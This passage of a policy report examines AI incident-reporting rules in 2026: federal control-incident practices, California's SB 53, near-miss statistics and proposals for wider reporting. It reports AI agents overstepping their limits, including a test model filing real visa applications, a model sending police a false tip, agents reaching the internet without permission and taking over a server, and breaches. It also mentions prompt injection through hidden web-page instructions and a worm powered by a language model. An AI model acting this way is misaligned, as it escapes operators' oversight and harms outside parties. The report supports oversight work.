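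A stronger demand followed in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

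The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded on October 9 that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents as a matter of national security. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) cites an Axios report that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The statement did not create a new legal duty, despite the word "mandates" in that headline. Delo notes that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government.

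On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

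The next day NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits on them or ability to oversee them. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach would probably both qualify.

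The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat such actions as instructed. If an agent emptied a bank account on a thief's instructions, the theft would therefore not count as a control incident, though it might be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

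Under the practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should first meet any existing legal duties to report, then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Companies should also keep logs that agents cannot alter and preserve the model itself where an investigation needs it. Although the practices are not binding, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

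California could give federal guidance more force. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chose to follow the designated federal standard would then violate California law by breaking it. The October practices may be a poor candidate for designation because reporting to NIST and the NSA is voluntary under them.

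As of early December, the reporting system was still in preparation. Michael told the task force on November 12 that he was making progress on national standards for reporting, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response and study what AI incident reports should contain. Companies that signed the accord have promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and want the independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

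The NIST centre that is supposed to receive voluntary reports is small. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Companies may therefore hesitate to send it sensitive reports, and the public may never learn what the reports contained.

### What a harm threshold leaves out

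Three of California's four categories of reportable incidents require harm that has already occurred, and one of those three requires a catastrophe. The state's first summary of reports, due in January 2027, could therefore contain few incidents or none.

An incident summary for 2026 that listed no cases would be little evidence of how safe the models were. Between July and October, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half affected somebody outside the company. The article, by a co-founder of a security firm, gives a total of more than 80 cases based on his own method. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and the gap between the totals also shows how much they depend on what counts as a case.

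The reports can also legally arrive long after an incident, because the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers it. On July 18 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic did not notice for 72 days. If SB 53 had covered this incident, a report 87 days after the tip would still have been on time. To measure how long developers take to discover incidents, a regulator needs the dates of both the incident and its discovery, but California's form does not explicitly ask for the date of discovery.

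Finally, a harm threshold leaves out most near misses, so a state that collects reports of only the most serious harms has no record of the events that could warn of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, alongside events that caused harm. The Hugging Face breach was a near miss by California's standard of death, injury or catastrophe, although the federal agencies would call it an incident.

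### How much sooner near misses give an answer

Counting near misses gives an answer sooner because they are more common than harmful events. Hospital studies have estimated that they are 300 times as frequent, according to Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of the same research. Nobody has established a ratio for AI agents, so the figure is only an example.

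Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week and cause one harmful breach per 10 million tasks. If there are 300 near misses for every harmful breach, a near miss occurs about once in 33,000 tasks. The last row of the table is for a safeguard that halves both rates. It uses the earlier result that observing 6 events when 12 were expected is just enough to show an improvement.

| | Harmful breaches | Near misses |
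|---|---|---|
| Expected number per year | About 5 | About 1,560 |
| Time for a 95% chance of seeing at least one | 30 weeks | Less than a day |
| Time to show that the safeguard lowers the rate | More than 2 years | About 3 days |

The company would probably replace its model before it could tell from harmful breaches whether the safeguard worked. It could tell from near misses within a week if it detected them consistently.

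That answer is useful only if near misses and harmful breaches fall together. Suppose the safeguard blocks clumsy attempts to break into other systems, which make up half of the near misses, but does nothing against the rare skilled attempts that succeed. Near misses would fall from 300 to 150 for every harmful breach, and the company would report a 50% improvement with as many victims as before. The near-miss count can also rise when safety improves, because better monitoring can stop an attack that would otherwise have become a harmful breach, and can detect attempts that used to go unnoticed.

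To learn the ratio of near misses to harmful breaches, the company must count both, and harmful breaches accumulate slowly. After two years it might have 3,000 near misses and 10 harmful breaches. It would estimate the ratio at 300 to one, but given the margin of error on a count of 10, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 160 to 620 to one. The agents would also have changed by then, so the ratio might no longer apply.

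The definition of a near miss also matters. The same summary says that 82% of safety events in hospitals cause no injury and 18% cause a minor one, which is fewer than five harmless events for each harmful one. This is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 300 unless the two figures cover different kinds of event. Reports of near misses involving agents should therefore state how far the agent got and what stopped it. An agent that steals a working password before an alert employee stops it has come much closer to causing harm than one that software blocks on its first attempt.

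### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI published seven recommendations by Zaheed Kara in September 2026. The table pairs each one with a 2026 event that illustrates the problem the recommendation addresses.

| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May, weeks before the breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach happened during a test |
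| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided which dates and questions outsiders could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face reported the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Hugging Face had to match two sets of logs to reconstruct the attack |
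| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI confirmed the hijacking of a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after shutting down a server that its agents had taken over |

The first recommendation, requiring companies to report near misses, would do the most to change what regulators receive. SB 53 already covers internal use, so extending a law to testing achieves little if companies still have to report only incidents that cause death or injury. Reports of near misses would have given the authorities a reason to question OpenAI in May or June. The authorities might still not have prevented the July breach, since OpenAI had the same warnings and continued its tests.

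GovAI's proposals concentrate on the developers of frontier models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab responding to New York's law, argues that this focus is too narrow. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power reveals little about how dangerous an agent is, because the danger also depends on how independently the agent works, where people use it and which tools it has. For example, the AI assistant that altered a gym's bookings could do so because it had access to the booking system.

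Open models make the problem harder because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer, where its developer cannot see what it does. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The demonstration doesn't show how often this happens in the world. But if someone released a worm like this, the owners of the infected computers would have the evidence, and the model's developer might have nothing to report.

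Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer of a model to the business that uses it. This would include smaller companies that have never trained a model and have no duty to report under SB 53. Several companies would also report the same breach, so an agency would have to match their reports to avoid counting it more than once. Matias and Zhang acknowledge that no standards for AI incidents exist yet and call for developing them.

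Matias and Zhang list regular audits among New York's requirements, but they link to the text of the 2025 bill, so the law that takes effect in January may not require them.

### Objections to reporting more

A wider duty would cost money. The October practices call for a written review after an incident and for preserving models, logs and even actions the system rejected. National Law Review warns that companies will have to reconcile keeping these records with their policies on deleting personal data. A large developer can afford a full review of every serious incident, but a business with one booking assistant probably can't. A short form and a duty to keep the logs for a fixed period would be more realistic for small companies.

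Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A detailed report could show attackers which weaknesses a company has not yet repaired, which is a good reason to delay publication. California goes further by exempting the reports from its public records law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the public may not be able to see the reports and that it is unclear what will follow from them. The yearly summary helps, but with so few frontier developers, readers may guess which company an anonymised incident involved. If officials respond by removing more details, other developers will learn less from the summary.

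Companies also have reason to fear that a candid report will be used against them in court. Hoefer notes that a report of what failed and when engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as other developers. At its November meeting, the Super Intelligence Force encouraged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. The aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

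Other accounts describe the advice differently. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that it would protect companies whose defences AI overwhelms, and UA.News describes incentives for operators of critical infrastructure. Relief for the targets of attacks would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI. Broad protection for developers would weaken their reason to prevent breaches. American aviation offers a narrower model, which waives penalties for mistakes that pilots report promptly.

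The last objection is that trivial reports would bury the serious ones. At 300 near misses for every harmful breach, an agency that learned of 10 harmful breaches a year would also receive 3,000 reports of near misses. If each took two hours to read, that would be 6,000 hours of work, enough to occupy three or four full-time analysts. This is manageable, but the number of reports could be far higher if companies had to report every action their software blocked.

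*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* studies nine safety-critical industries and discusses combining mandatory reporting above certain thresholds with voluntary channels. For AI agents, companies could report serious near misses individually and the rest as monthly totals. They could also report how many tasks their agents performed and how thoroughly they searched for near misses.
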